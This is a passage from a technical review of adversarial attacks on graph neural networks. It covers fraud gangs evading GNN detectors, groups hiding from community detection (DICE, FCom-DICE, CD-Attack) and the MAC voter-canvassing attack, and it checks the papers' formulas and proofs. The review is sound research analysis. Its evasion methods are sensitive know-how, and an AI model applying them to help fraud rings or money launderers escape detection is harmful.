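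Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat to GNN detectors. However, $B$ measures a gang's neighbourhood rather than its number of members, and a gang of two well-connected articles can have a $B$ of several hundred. $B$ also sets the budget through the formula for $\Delta$. Every gang in the smallest category may add exactly one node, with at most nine links, while every gang in the largest may add at least 50 nodes. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of gang size from the effect of a larger budget.

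Wang and colleagues' earlier attack on fake news detectors suggests that the budget matters a great deal. The attacker had a fixed number of paid workers, 50 on the GossipCop data. Against a GCN, the attack flipped 22% of the fake posts shared by fewer than ten users but only 2% of those shared by at least a hundred. With a fixed budget, well-connected targets are therefore harder to convert, as they were on Wang and Gong's Facebook graph. Large gangs are more dangerous if they can add nodes in proportion to their neighbourhoods, which is plausible for an organised criminal group but is an assumption of the experiment.

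### Defences and later attacks

Choi and colleagues propose that detectors look for signs of collusion, such as how the neighbourhood around suspicious nodes divides into groups. They also suggest training detectors on attacks produced by generative models, but they tested neither idea. At the attack budgets they used, there may be a simpler clue, since dozens of new articles that all attach to the same small set of old ones would be conspicuous.

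Wang and colleagues recommend watching what an account shares after it spreads a suspicious post, even if its record looks good. In their experiments, paid workers who had previously shared only genuine news influenced the detectors more than bots did. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) looks for added nodes whose attributes don't fit their surroundings, without needing labelled examples of attacks. In the attack it considers, the added node must itself escape detection, whereas a gang can sacrifice its new nodes as long as the old ones escape detection.

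It is unclear whether a platform could spot MonTi's new nodes. MonTi keeps each continuous attribute within its normal range, but the combination of values may still be unusual. *JANUS* (2025) addresses this weakness by matching the overall distribution of the new nodes' attributes to that of real nodes. A gang could try the same, but realistic attributes may weaken the attack. In the ablations, MonTi lost most of its effect on GAGA when the new nodes' attributes were copied from real nodes.

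Many later attacks that add nodes don't target groups. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), which uses language models to write the new nodes' text, defines its goal for one target at a time. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) generates attributes and links jointly, as MonTi does, but its tests allow one new node and one link per target.

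Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, aim at the whole graph. Their victims are GNNs that use a language model to turn each node's text into attributes. The attacker adds nodes before training and can query the classifier but not inspect it. An evolutionary search chooses each new node's links and a class from which to copy text features, and gives a plan $s$ for a new node $u$ the score

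$$\text{Fitness}(s) = \alpha\, \frac{1}{|N_2(u)|} \sum_{v \in N_2(u)} |C_v - C'_v| + \beta\, \text{PR}(u)$$

Here $N_2(u)$ is the set of nodes within two links of $u$, $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the classifier's confidence in its label for $v$ before and after the change, and $\text{PR}(u)$ is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. Adding new nodes equal to 5% of the graph lowered accuracy on Cora from 80.95% to 62.02%, slightly below the 62.59% reached with an adapted version of Nettack. On Pubmed, accuracy fell from 71.65% to 42.05%.

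A fraud gang couldn't use this score unchanged. The first part rewards any change in confidence, so a new node that made the detector more certain of the gang's guilt would score as well as one that hid it. The second part rewards influence over the whole graph, most of which is useless to the gang. If both parts were replaced with the capped sum over the gang's members, the search would have the right goal and wouldn't need a surrogate, but it would need many queries to the detector, which MonTi's gang doesn't have.

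## Hiding a community from an algorithm that looks for communities

MonTi's gang wanted the detector to label every original member "benign". Some groups instead face an algorithm that divides a network into communities without assigning such labels. An investigator who has identified one money launderer can then check who else is in the same community. To avoid being found this way, the members need the algorithm to stop putting them in the same community.

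### Delete links inside, add links outside

In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), a rule that people can follow without technical knowledge. A group with a budget of $b$ link changes deletes $d$ links among its own members and uses the other $b-d$ changes to link members to outsiders. On Facebook, this means unfriending some members and sending friend requests to people outside the group.

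DICE works against modularity, a score that many community detection algorithms try to maximise:

$$Q = \sum_C \left[\frac{L_C}{m} - \left(\frac{K_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_C$ is the number inside community $C$, and $K_C$ is the sum of its members' link counts. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the community by chance. Suppose a graph has 1,000 links, and a community has 40 internal links and 20 links to outsiders. The community contributes 0.0375 to the score. If its members delete ten internal links and add ten external ones, it contributes only 0.0280, so an algorithm that uses this score is less likely to keep it whole.

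Waniek and colleagues measure concealment with two scores, which later papers call $M_1$ and $M_2$. Let $C^*$ be the group, $C_1, \dots, C_K$ the communities that the algorithm finds, $s$ the number of these that contain at least one member, and $n$ the number of nodes. Then

$$M_1 = \frac{s-1}{(K-1)\,\max_i |C_i \cap C^*|}, \qquad M_2 = \sum_{i:\,C_i \cap C^* \neq \emptyset} \frac{|C_i \setminus C^*|}{n-|C^*|}$$

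$M_1$ is high when the members are spread evenly over many communities. $M_2$ is the share of outsiders who are in a community with at least one member. For example, a group might have 40 members in a graph of 1,000 nodes, where the algorithm finds 25 communities.

| What the algorithm finds | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The group exactly | 0 | 0 |
| 39 members together, one among 200 outsiders | 0.001 | 0.21 |
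| The whole group merged with 480 outsiders | 0 | 0.50 |
| Eight members in each of five communities with 192 outsiders in all | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| Two members in each of 20 communities with 768 outsiders in all | 0.40 | 0.80 |

$M_2$ can be misleading on its own, because one stray member raises it as much as a five-way split does. $M_1$ distinguishes those two cases but stays close to zero unless the group breaks into very small pieces.

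Waniek and colleagues tested DICE on three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and randomly generated graphs. They ran seven detection algorithms, each time trying to hide the community of median size with about one randomly chosen link change per member. DICE was least effective against Infomap, which looks for groups of nodes where a random walk tends to stay. The balance between deletions and additions made little difference, which helps the group because adding a link requires an outsider's consent and deleting one doesn't.

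### Why GNNs are harder to fool

Those seven algorithms used only links. GNN-based clustering also uses attributes, and it passes them along links for several steps. A common example is DMoN, which learns communities without labelled examples by maximising a smooth version of modularity. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \text{SeLU}\left(\hat{A}H^{(l)}W + XW_{\text{skip}}\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the scaled adjacency matrix without self-links and SeLU is a non-linear function similar to the ReLU. The term $XW_{\text{skip}}$ feeds each node's own attributes into every layer, whatever its links are. Two members of a chess club who unfriend each other therefore still look alike if both profiles mention chess. They probably also have friends in common, through whom their representations continue to mix. DICE's new links may not help much either, because they go to random outsiders,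 whose differing attributes partly cancel out.

In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, the 2025 study described below, DICE with one link change per target had no effect on either score for a GNN-based detector on Cora or on a network of Amazon products.

### Two factors that decide how well a group can hide

*Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (Manatova, Moriano and Camp, 2026) studies a network operator who wants to hide one community, such as a set of important machines in an infrastructure network, from an adversary's GNN while changing the graph as little as possible. The operator wants high values of $M_1$ and $M_2$ within a fixed budget of link changes.

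To find out what makes a community easy to hide, Manatova and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with an average of 25 links each. They varied the share of a node's links that led outside its community from 1% to 50%. Each node had 32 numerical attributes, and the researchers varied how far apart the communities' average attributes were. They then applied DICE to each community with budgets from 1% to 100% of its internal links, and ran DMoN on the altered graphs.

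DICE worked best when half of all links already crossed community boundaries and the attributes overlapped heavily. $M_2$ then approached 0.8, but $M_1$ never exceeded about 0.175 in any setting. Using more of the budget for deletions generally hid the community better.

Manatova and colleagues next trained a model to predict the two scores from nine properties of each community before any changes. They used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to see which properties mattered.

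| Property | Share of importance for $M_1$ | Share of importance for $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of outside links to inside links | 49% | 45% |
| Distance between the community's average attributes and those of other communities | 37% | 33% |
| The other seven, including size and several measures of centrality | 14% | 21% |

A community is easier to hide if it has many outside links for each inside link and if its attributes resemble those of other communities. These two properties, shown in the first two rows, account for 86% and 79% of what the model could predict, but the model explained only 55% of the variation in $M_1$ and 69% in $M_2$. The experiment also deliberately varied these two properties over a wide range, which made them more likely to rank highest. The other properties could matter more in real networks where communities differ more in size or position.

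The ranking fits earlier tests. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* also found that clearly defined communities held up better under attack, and that DMoN was especially resilient to targeted changes. DMoN is therefore a hard test for methods that hide communities.

### Changing attributes as well as links

Manatova and colleagues' own method, FCom-DICE, deletes random internal links as DICE does, but adds links differently. For each new link, it

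- picks a random member of the group
- finds the outside community whose average attributes are closest to that member's
- links the member to a random node in that community
- replaces the member's attributes with that community's average.

(The printed pseudocode selects the largest distance instead of the smallest. This seems to be a slip, since the text describes the nearest community.)

FCom-DICE improved most on DICE for the communities that were hardest to hide. When only 1% of links led out of a community, it raised $M_1$ by more than 2,000% and $M_2$ by more than 500% at moderate attribute distances. Percentages that large are possible only because DICE's own scores were so low in those cases. When the attributes overlapped almost completely, the improvement could be as small as 8.2% for $M_1$ and 2.1% for $M_2$.

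The comparison also favours FCom-DICE because the budget counts only links. Each time FCom-DICE adds a link, it also rewrites one member's attributes without using any of the budget. In a community of 40 with 450 internal links, a budget of 20% allows 90 link changes. If half of them are additions, FCom-DICE will rewrite the attributes of about 27 members. This may be why its scores levelled off at budgets of 20–30%, since by then most of the community has new attributes.

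Such large changes might be noticeable. In Manatova and colleagues' tests, the distribution of link counts still passed as normal at budgets up to 15%, and the attributes still passed with up to 20 altered nodes. FCom-DICE reached its best results at budgets above 15%, and in the example it also alters more than 20 nodes. Members who move towards the same community also end up with identical attributes, which a simple search for duplicates would find.

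Manatova and colleagues also tested three real networks: 2,405 Wikipedia pages, 4,039 Facebook users and 7,880 Bitcoin transactions. They used the groups that a modularity method found consistently over 50 runs as communities, because the supplied labels didn't describe communities. Against DMoN, FCom-DICE improved on DICE most for Wikipedia, moderately for Bitcoin and least for Facebook, though the gain in $M_1$ was considerably larger with the original Facebook attributes. When generated attributes overlapped heavily, FCom-DICE did little better than DICE and sometimes slightly worse.

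Results against two other GNN methods, DiffPool and MinCut, were weaker and sometimes negative. These methods often put nearly all nodes into one or a few huge communities, which gives an $M_2$ close to 1 and an $M_1$ close to 0 before any attack. The detector already fails to find the group, so trying to hide it further has little benefit.

### When the defender answers back

*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two members of a money-laundering group in a network of transactions. The detector initially puts both in one community, so exposing one casts suspicion on the other. Deleting a single link makes the detector put them in different communities.

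Their attack, CD-Attack, plans its changes on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN that learns communities with few links between them. The surrogate gives each node $i$ a row $C_i$ of probabilities, one for each community. CD-Attack then looks for the link changes near the targets that maximise

$$\min_{i,j \in T,\; i \neq j} \text{KL}(C_i \,\|\, C_j)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever two targets are still most alike, just as an attacker who has to convert everyone must concentrate on the hardest target.

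The defender doesn't know which links the attacker changed. CD-Defense edits the altered graph to reduce

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \hat{A}_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is now the altered adjacency matrix and $x_i$ is an attribute of node $i$. This favours adding links between similar nodes and deleting links between dissimilar ones. It relies on homophily, so it could also delete an honest friendship between two very different people.

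In the full game, CD-Game, the attacker moves first, anticipating the defender's best response. Niu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of choices that neither side can improve on in this order of play. The proof relies on both sides having finitely many options, and doesn't guarantee that the gradient search will find the equilibrium.

The table gives both scores as percentages. The budget was one link change per target.

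| Network | Score | Before | DICE | CD-Attack | CD-Attack, then defence | CD-Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (co-authors) | $M_1$ | 3.61 | 4.23 | 6.06 | 3.58 | 4.54 |
| DBLP (co-authors) | $M_2$ | 34.11 | 36.22 | 44.89 | 35.67 | 41.02 |
| Cora | $M_1$ | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.82 | 3.32 | 3.58 |
| Cora | $M_2$ | 53.55 | 53.55 | 64.52 | 55.73 | 61.02 |
| Flickr (images) | $M_1$ | 4.63 | 5.08 | 7.18 | 4.87 | 6.13 |
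| Flickr (images) | $M_2$ | 47.35 | 48.16 | 54.16 | 50.17 | 52.67 |

CD-Attack clearly beat DICE, but it did not come close to scattering the targets. In DBLP, each target set had ten authors. If the detector found ten communities, an $M_1$ of 3.61% corresponds to roughly three communities with six targets in the largest. The 6.06% after the attack corresponds to about four, with five or six targets still together.

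On DBLP, an attacker who ignored the defence lost the whole gain in $M_1$ and most of the gain in $M_2$. An attacker who anticipated it kept 38% of the gain in $M_1$ and 64% of the gain in $M_2$ by choosing less obvious links. In one small example, deleting the most influential link changed the community of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the defender restored the link. The attacker who anticipated the defence instead changed two less conspicuous links, and the defender's edit didn't undo either change.

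The attack also transferred to two classic algorithms that use only links. On DBLP, it raised $M_1$ from 4.02% to 5.86% for Louvain and from 4.21% to 5.63% for Leiden.

### Attack or privacy protection?

Whether hiding a community counts as an attack depends on who does it and from whom. Niu and colleagues treat the person hiding the group as the attacker, while Manatova and colleagues treat that person as the defender and whoever runs the detector as the adversary. Waniek and colleagues considered both cases, since DICE could help activists hide from an authoritarian government or terrorists hide from the police. The person's position in the network also matters, because an operator can rewrite links and attributes directly, whereas activists have to persuade outsiders to accept their friend requests.

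All three studies assume that each node belongs to exactly one community, which may make hiding look easier than it is. *Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection* (Loi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) studies how to protect the privacy of a person whose community might reveal their politics or health. The researchers had the person link to a few new accounts that were randomly linked to each other. This often worked about as well as an earlier method based on reinforcement learning when the algorithm allowed one community per person, but it mostly failed when the algorithm allowed several, because a person can then join a new community without leaving the old one.

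### Scattering a group and converting it

A group that wants to scatter needs different changes than an attacker who wants to convert a group to one label. In the earlier example of a hub and three leaves, two links to the hub converted all four targets. Those links would not help the group scatter, because all four targets still have the same label. If a detector put them in one community, $M_1$ would be 0, the same as for a fully exposed group. The obvious way to scatter them is to cut the hub's links to the leaves. But an attacker who cut those links first would need four new links to convert the targets, one for each, instead of two.

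Links within the community can also hinder its conversion at first, because members with the old label reinforce it in each other. Once enough members have converted, these links help. Wang and Gong's attack on random Facebook accounts relied almost entirely on adding links, whereas Manatova and colleagues found deleting links more useful for hiding.

Converting a community to a desired label requires new links and attribute changes that move all its members towards that label, whereas scattering it requires different changes for different members, so that they move towards different communities. FCom-DICE doesn't ensure that members scatter, because members of a community tend to have similar attributes, and many of them may choose the same nearest community and end up together again.

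Niu and colleagues had to change their goal when they wanted a particular result. They treated the pixels of a traffic sign as nodes and tried to make the detector divide the image so that it showed a 6 instead of a 5. The targeted pixels near the tail of the 5 had to join the digit, so spreading them over many communities would not have worked.

Partial success is also worth less when hiding a community than when changing its labels. A campaign that converts 60 of a rival party's 100 voters has gained 60 votes, even if the other 40 don't move. If the algorithm assigns 60 members of a money-laundering ring to other communities but keeps 40 together, an investigator who catches one of the 40 can still find the other 39.

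## Converting a rival community: the problem and the algorithm

Sharma and Singh call their election campaign's problem "minimum budget adversarial community canvassing". Unlike in the attacks described so far, the attackers' numbers grow as they succeed, because each converted voter can help convert the next.

### The canvassing problem

The election has two parties, and the voters belong to one social network. Their attributes are yes-or-no facts they share online. A GNN trains on a few voters whose side is publicly known and fixed, then predicts each voter's side from links and attributes. The attackers' side has label 0 and the rival side has label 1.

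At the start, the attacking set $S$ contains the training voters with label 0, and the target set $T$ contains the test voters whom the classifier assigns to side 1. The attackers have to change $C$ of these predicted labels from 1 to 0, no matter whose. They can

- add a link between an attacker and a target, at a cost of 1
- change the attributes of an attacker, at a cost of 1 per attribute.

A target whose predicted label changes leaves $T$ and joins $S$. From then on, the attackers can link it to the remaining targets and alter its attributes. The goal is the least-budget one from the earlier list of five, with the cost added up over all the steps:

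$$\min \sum_t \left(\ell_t + \lVert X^t - X^{t-1} \rVert_1\right) \quad \text{subject to at least } C \text{ conversions}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the number of links added in step $t$, and the second term is the number of attributes changed in that step. The order of the changes doesn't affect the cost, but it matters because a link between two targets is forbidden until one of them has converted.

The attackers know the classifier's weights, which stay fixed throughout, so this is an evasion attack with full knowledge. That is less demanding than it sounds. The attackers train the classifier themselves, as a stand-in for the voters, and need only the links, the attributes and a few known labels. (Whether real voters would follow the stand-in is another matter.)

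Sharma and Singh leave out links between two attackers, and the removal of links from attackers to targets, on the grounds that neither would help. The hub with three leaves is a counterexample to the first claim. Converting the leaves takes a second link to the hub, but under the canvassing rules the hub joins the attacking set after the first link, so the second is no longer allowed. Removing links can also help. In a GCN, an attacker with ten links, counting the self-link, gains about 5% more influence on each remaining neighbour by dropping one neighbour.

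### Is the cheapest attack hard to find?

Sharma and Singh prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items with values $v_i$ and weights $w_i$ weighs at most $W$ and is worth at least $V$.

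The proof turns each knapsack item into an attacker. All the attackers already link to a single target $t$, and the link from attacker $i$ has weight $v_i$. Attacker $i$ has one attribute, with value $w_i$, and lowering it to 0 uses $w_i$ of the attack budget. The classifier converts $t$ when the links from attackers whose attribute is 0 have a total weight of at least $V$. The attackers can therefore convert $t$ within a budget of $W$ exactly when the answer to the knapsack question is yes.

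For example, suppose the three items have values 6, 5 and 4 and weights 5, 3 and 3, with $W = 6$ and $V = 9$. An attacker who starts with the most valuable link uses 5 of the 6 units on it and doesn't have enough left for another item. Setting the other two attributes to 0 uses exactly 6 units and converts the target.

The reduction is sound, but it concerns a rather different problem from the one Sharma and Singh pose. In the canvassing problem, links have no weights and each attribute change counts as 1, so the attackers in the star are interchangeable and we only need to count them. One could replace an attribute of 5 with five yes-or-no attributes, but a 30-digit number would then need up to $10^{30}$ of them. Large numbers are essential here because a standard method solves the knapsack problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of items times $W$.

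The proof also chooses the classifier to suit the items, whereas a campaign's classifier comes from training. This is a smaller problem, because the rule is ordinary. A ReLU can compute $\max(1-x, 0)$, which is 1 for an attribute of 0 and 0 for any positive whole number. Finally, the proof has only one target, so any difficulty it establishes does not come from choosing which voters to convert or in what order.

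*Dynamic Gradient Influencing for Viral Marketing Using Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma and Singh, 2025), a later version of the work about marketing instead of elections, has a proof in which order does matter. It replaces attackers with people who have adopted a product and targets with people who haven't. In the proof's construction, paying $w_i$ converts an intermediate node $s_i$, which then contributes $v_i$ towards converting a central node. If the contributions reach $V$, the central node converts and causes $n$ more nodes to convert. Reaching $n+1$ conversions therefore requires converting the central node.

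This version uses unweighted links, but its proof has a gap. For each item, the graph includes an adopter with attribute value $V-1$, and the problem allows adopters to form new links at a cost of 1 each. Whenever $V$ is at least 2, linking two of these adopters directly to the central node would convert it at a total cost of 2, regardless of the items' weights. The proof needs new links to be forbidden or given a high cost. This is easy to repair because the paper mentions link-specific costs as an extension, but the repaired proof again applies to a problem with unequal costs.

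Better evidence comes from work on related problems with a single target. Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, proved that explaining a prediction by finding the fewest link changes that would reverse it is NP-hard. Their proof uses only additions of unweighted links and reduces from set cover, which asks how to cover a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, showed that deciding whether a limited number of link changes can alter a node's label is hard even for one fixed GNN, so the difficulty doesn't depend on tailoring the classifier to each case.

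Neither result covers the canvassing problem exactly, because attackers in that problem can also edit attributes. Still, the problem is unlikely to be easy.

The problem is hard in the worst case, but small cases are often manageable. For a four-layer GNN that averages over neighbours, Lu and colleagues computed the exact number of link changes that each prediction on Cora could withstand. With a limit of ten minutes per paper, they failed on only 2 of the 2,708 papers. But they considered one node at a time and a fixed list of changeable links, and they knew of no exact tool that could handle more than four layers with 32 numbers per node in each. An attack that must convert hundreds of nodes has to use a good approximate method instead.

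### Ranking the possible changes

Sharma and Singh's approximate method is Dynamic Multi-Step Adversarial Canvassing, or MAC. It builds the attack one conversion at a time, always going for a target that it can convert with the fewest changes. To find out how many changes a target $v$ needs, MAC first ranks all the permitted ones by how much they should help. It uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\ln p_v$$

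where $p_v$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $v$ being on the rival side. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, so maximising it would make the classifier more certain that $v$ is a rival.) The scores of the possible changes are then

$$\hat{P}_A = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(v)}{\partial A_{S,T}} + \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(v)}{\partial A_{T,S}}\right)^{\top}\right) \circ P_A,\; 0\right\}$$

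$$\hat{P}_X = \max\left\{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(v)}{\partial X_S} \circ P_X,\; 0\right\}$$

$A_{S,T}$ is the part of the adjacency matrix with a row for each attacker and a column for each target, and $X_S$ holds the attackers' attributes. $P_A$ is 1 for an unlinked pair and 0 for a linked pair, which removes existing links from the ranking. $P_X$ is 1 for an attribute that is off and −1 for one that is on, since switching an attribute off has the opposite effect. Taking the maximum with 0 discards changes that would strengthen the target's current label.

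The factor of one half may bias the ranking against links. An undirected link appears twice in the adjacency matrix, so adding it changes both entries, and its estimated effect is the sum of the two gradients. The formula uses their average instead. This doesn't change the order of the links among themselves, but if links and attributes share one ranking, it underscores links by a factor of two relative to attributes.

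MAC computes these gradients once for each target, whereas FGA recomputes them after every change. Sharma and Singh found recomputing largely unnecessary. Zügner and colleagues objected that gradients can misjudge the effect of a whole link, but in MAC this can only put the changes in a poor order, because MAC decides whether a target has converted by applying the changes and running the classifier.

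A cheaper option would be to estimate the conversions from the gradients too. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which describes attacks on a classifier's stated confidence, does this for single link changes. Its attacker wants to leave the labels alone and so avoids any link for which the estimated margin falls below zero:

$$m_u + \frac{\partial m_u}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij} < 0$$

Here $m_u$ is the margin of node $u$, and $\Delta A_{ij}$ is 1 for an added link and −1 for a removed one. For a canvassing attack, the same estimate would indicate the useful links, but its errors could add up over a dozen changes.

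### Finding each target's least budget

Once the changes are ranked, MAC looks for the smallest number $B(v)$ such that making the top $B(v)$ changes converts $v$. It finds an upper limit by doubling the number of changes, then narrows the range by bisection. This is faster than adding one change at a time when a target needs many.

In Sharma and Singh's pseudocode, the search starts from the target's number of links and doubles it before the first test. Suppose a target has three links and needs ten changes. The top six changes fail and the top twelve succeed, so the search then tests midpoints in the range up to twelve. Six fail again, nine fail and ten succeed, so it returns ten. This takes five runs of the classifier instead of ten, and the saving grows with the budget. If the doubled number exceeds the largest number of links on any node, the search gives up on the target.

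Bisection assumes that making more changes never undoes a conversion. When six changes fail, the search rules out every smaller number without testing it, so it misses any conversion that four changes would have achieved.

This can happen in a very simple classifier. Suppose a node's score is the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, and a node converts when its score is negative. A target and its only neighbour both have a value of 0.4. One attacker has a value of −1, and the others, who are known supporters of the attacking side but resemble its rivals, have a value of 0.3. Only links can change. At the start, every attacker's value is below the target's average of 0.4, so the gradient indicates that a link to any attacker would lower the target's score, with the link to the attacker at −1 lowering it most.

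That one link lowers the score to −0.067 and converts the target. Adding the second link raises the score to 0.025, because 0.3 is above the new average. Since the target has one link, the search begins with two changes, and it fails. It doubles the number of changes to four, where the score is 0.117, and keeps failing. It then reports that the target can't be converted, although a single link is enough.

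Such reversals also occur with measures other than averages. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) measures an attack by how much it changes the set of nodes within a few links of the target, and proves that changing more links can reduce this effect.

Even if extra changes never weaken the attack, $B(v)$ is only the smallest number of changes that works in MAC's order, and another combination might need fewer. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* searches for the best set of links within a trial budget instead of following a fixed order. It then raises the budget if the attack fails or lowers it if the attack succeeds, and searches again. This should give smaller budgets when the gradients order the links badly, but it needs a full search for each trial budget, where MAC needs one run of the classifier.

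### Choosing between equally cheap targets

Several targets often have the same least budget. Since a converted target becomes an attacker, MAC prefers the one that would be most useful afterwards:

$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in N} I(v), \qquad N = \arg\min_{w \in T} B(w)$$

$I(v)$ is the look-ahead influence of $v$. To estimate it, MAC finds the changes to $v$'s own attributes that would do most to push the remaining targets towards the attackers' side, and measures how far the classifier's probabilities would move. In slightly simplified form,

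$$I(v) = \sum_{u \in T \setminus \{v\}} \left[\pi_u(G_v) - \pi_u(G)\right]$$

where $\pi_u$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $u$ being on the attackers' side, $G$ is the present graph, and $G_v$ is the graph with $v$'s attributes changed.

The influence that Sharma and Singh call "second-order" is second-order only in the sense that it accounts for two steps, first the conversion of $v$ and then the effect $v$ could have on others. It doesn't involve second derivatives such as $\partial^2 \mathcal{L} / \partial X_v\, \partial A_{vu}$, which would measure how the effect of a link between $v$ and $u$ on $\mathcal{L}$ changes as $v$'s attributes change. MAC uses first derivatives to choose the attributes, switches them fully on or off, and compares the classifier's output before and after.

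Sharma and Singh's marketing version comes closer to that second derivative. It makes the best $k$ attribute changes to $v$ on a trial basis and then takes the gradient for each possible new link from $v$:

$$I(v) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{u \in T} \max\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{infl}}}{\partial A_{vu}},\, 0\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{infl}}$ is the sum, over all remaining targets, of the score for the attackers' side minus the score for the rival side. The two first-order calculations are still separate, because switching the attributes to whole values between them prevents derivatives from passing from the second back to the first.

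This difference affects which voters look influential. In a two-layer GNN, changing attributes affects only nodes within two links of $v$, so the canvassing version favours voters who already have suitable targets nearby. The marketing version also counts links that $v$ could make later. However, its loss is the plain negated sum of margins, so it also counts influence over hopeless targets.

Both versions use influence mainly to break ties. They choose a target that needs one change and has no influence before a target that needs two changes but could make a whole neighbourhood easier to convert.

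### Making the changes and repeating

MAC makes the top $B(v^*)$ changes for the chosen target. If $I(v^*)$ passes a threshold, it also makes the $k$ attribute changes tested in the look-ahead step. The threshold keeps MAC from using attribute changes on voters who have nobody useful to influence. MAC then runs the classifier again, moves every newly converted voter from $T$ to $S$, and repeats the process with the remaining targets. It stops once it has converted $C$ voters.

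The 2024 pseudocode leaves the $k$ attribute changes out of the total cost, although the problem definition includes them. For example, if $k = 4$ and an attack made these changes at 100 voters, the pseudocode would understate the total cost by 400. The published marketing version includes them.

The changes made for one target can convert others by accident. The marketing version accounts for this by subtracting the number of people converted from each target's budget before choosing the lowest. A target that needs three changes and converts four people has an adjusted budget of −1, so it is chosen before one that needs a single change and converts nobody else. But subtraction can give odd results for larger numbers. Twenty changes that convert 15 people get an adjusted budget of 5, while three changes that convert one person get 2, so the second target is chosen first even though it needs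 3 changes per person instead of 1.33. Dividing the number of changes by the number of conversions would avoid this.

Sharma and Singh give MAC's running time as

$$O\left(|V|^2 \cdot |E| \cdot \log \Delta\right)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of voters, $|E|$ the number of links and $\Delta$ the largest budget that the search allows for one target. MAC may need up to $|V|$ steps, and each step may examine up to $|V|$ targets. For each target, the search runs the classifier about $\log \Delta$ times, and the time for one run grows in proportion to $|E|$.

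This takes something like $10^{11}$ operations on the network of 1,222 political blogs, which is manageable, but roughly $10^{24}$ on a network the size of Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, which has 21 million accounts.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to sort the possible changes. Sharma and Singh include this time in the marketing version and note that the number of unlinked pairs usually grows with the square of the number of nodes. The blog network has over 40 times as many unlinked pairs as links, though only pairs of an attacker and a target are candidates. To save time, the marketing version stores each target's budget and recomputes it only if the classifier's scores for that target have changed. For larger networks, a faster variant refreshes the budgets only about ten times during the attack.

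### Why one conversion makes the next one cheaper

In many older models of how opinions spread, including the voter model, people respond directly to the opinions of their neighbours. In one of them, the linear threshold model, people change their minds once the combined influence of neighbours who have already changed passes their personal threshold. Sharma and Singh show that a GNN without the ReLU follows a similar rule. Node $i$ converts in step $t$ if

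$$\sum_j \left[M^t_{ij}\,\alpha^{\top}\left(x^t_j - x^{t-1}_j\right) + \left(M^t_{ij} - M^{t-1}_{ij}\right)\alpha^{\top} x^{t-1}_j\right] > m^{t-1}_i$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the weight with which $j$'s attributes $x_j$ reach $i$, $\alpha$ is the direction in attribute space that separates the two sides, and $m_i$ is $i$'s margin. The first term is the effect of changed attributes and the second is the effect of changed links. The margin takes the place of the personal threshold.

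This formula doesn't use the neighbours' predicted labels, so a new label alone gives a voter no extra influence on friends. Conversion matters because it allows the attackers to change the voter's attributes and add links from the voter to other targets. The changes that caused the conversion may also have moved other voters' scores.

For example, three voters form a chain in which $a$ is linked to $b$, and $b$ to $c$. Their values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and each voter's score is again the average of their own value and their neighbours' values. The attackers own two accounts with a value of −1. Once a voter has converted, the attackers can change that voter's value to −1 at a cost of 1. At the start, converting $a$ takes one link, and converting $b$ or $c$ takes two.

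| Change | Total cost | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Links still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.400 | 0.567 | 0.750 | $a$: 1, $b$: 2, $c$: 2 |
| Link an attacker to $a$ | 1 | −0.067 | 0.567 | 0.750 | $b$: 2, $c$: 2 |
| Change $a$'s value | 2 | −0.467 | 0.167 | 0.750 | $b$: 1, $c$: 2 |
| Link an attacker to $b$ | 3 | −0.467 | −0.125 | 0.750 | $c$: 2 |
| Change $b$'s value | 4 | −1.000 | −0.525 | −0.050 | none |

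The attackers convert all three voters with four changes. Using links alone, they would have needed five. The conversion of $a$ does nothing for the attack on $b$ until the attackers change $a$'s value, which halves the number of links that $b$ needs. The same thing happens with $c$, which converts without receiving any new link. (With two rounds of averaging, the new links would also have moved the next voter's score a little.)

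With only one account, the attackers could reach $b$ and $c$ only by this route, because each of these voters needs two links at the start and one account can link to each only once.

With two accounts, however, MAC's order isn't the best one. MAC starts with $a$ because $a$ takes the fewest changes to convert. An attacker could instead add two links to $b$ and then change $b$'s value, which would convert both $a$ and $c$ with three changes in total. Voter $b$ has the most influence in the chain, but MAC would consider that influence only if $b$ took as few changes to convert as $a$.

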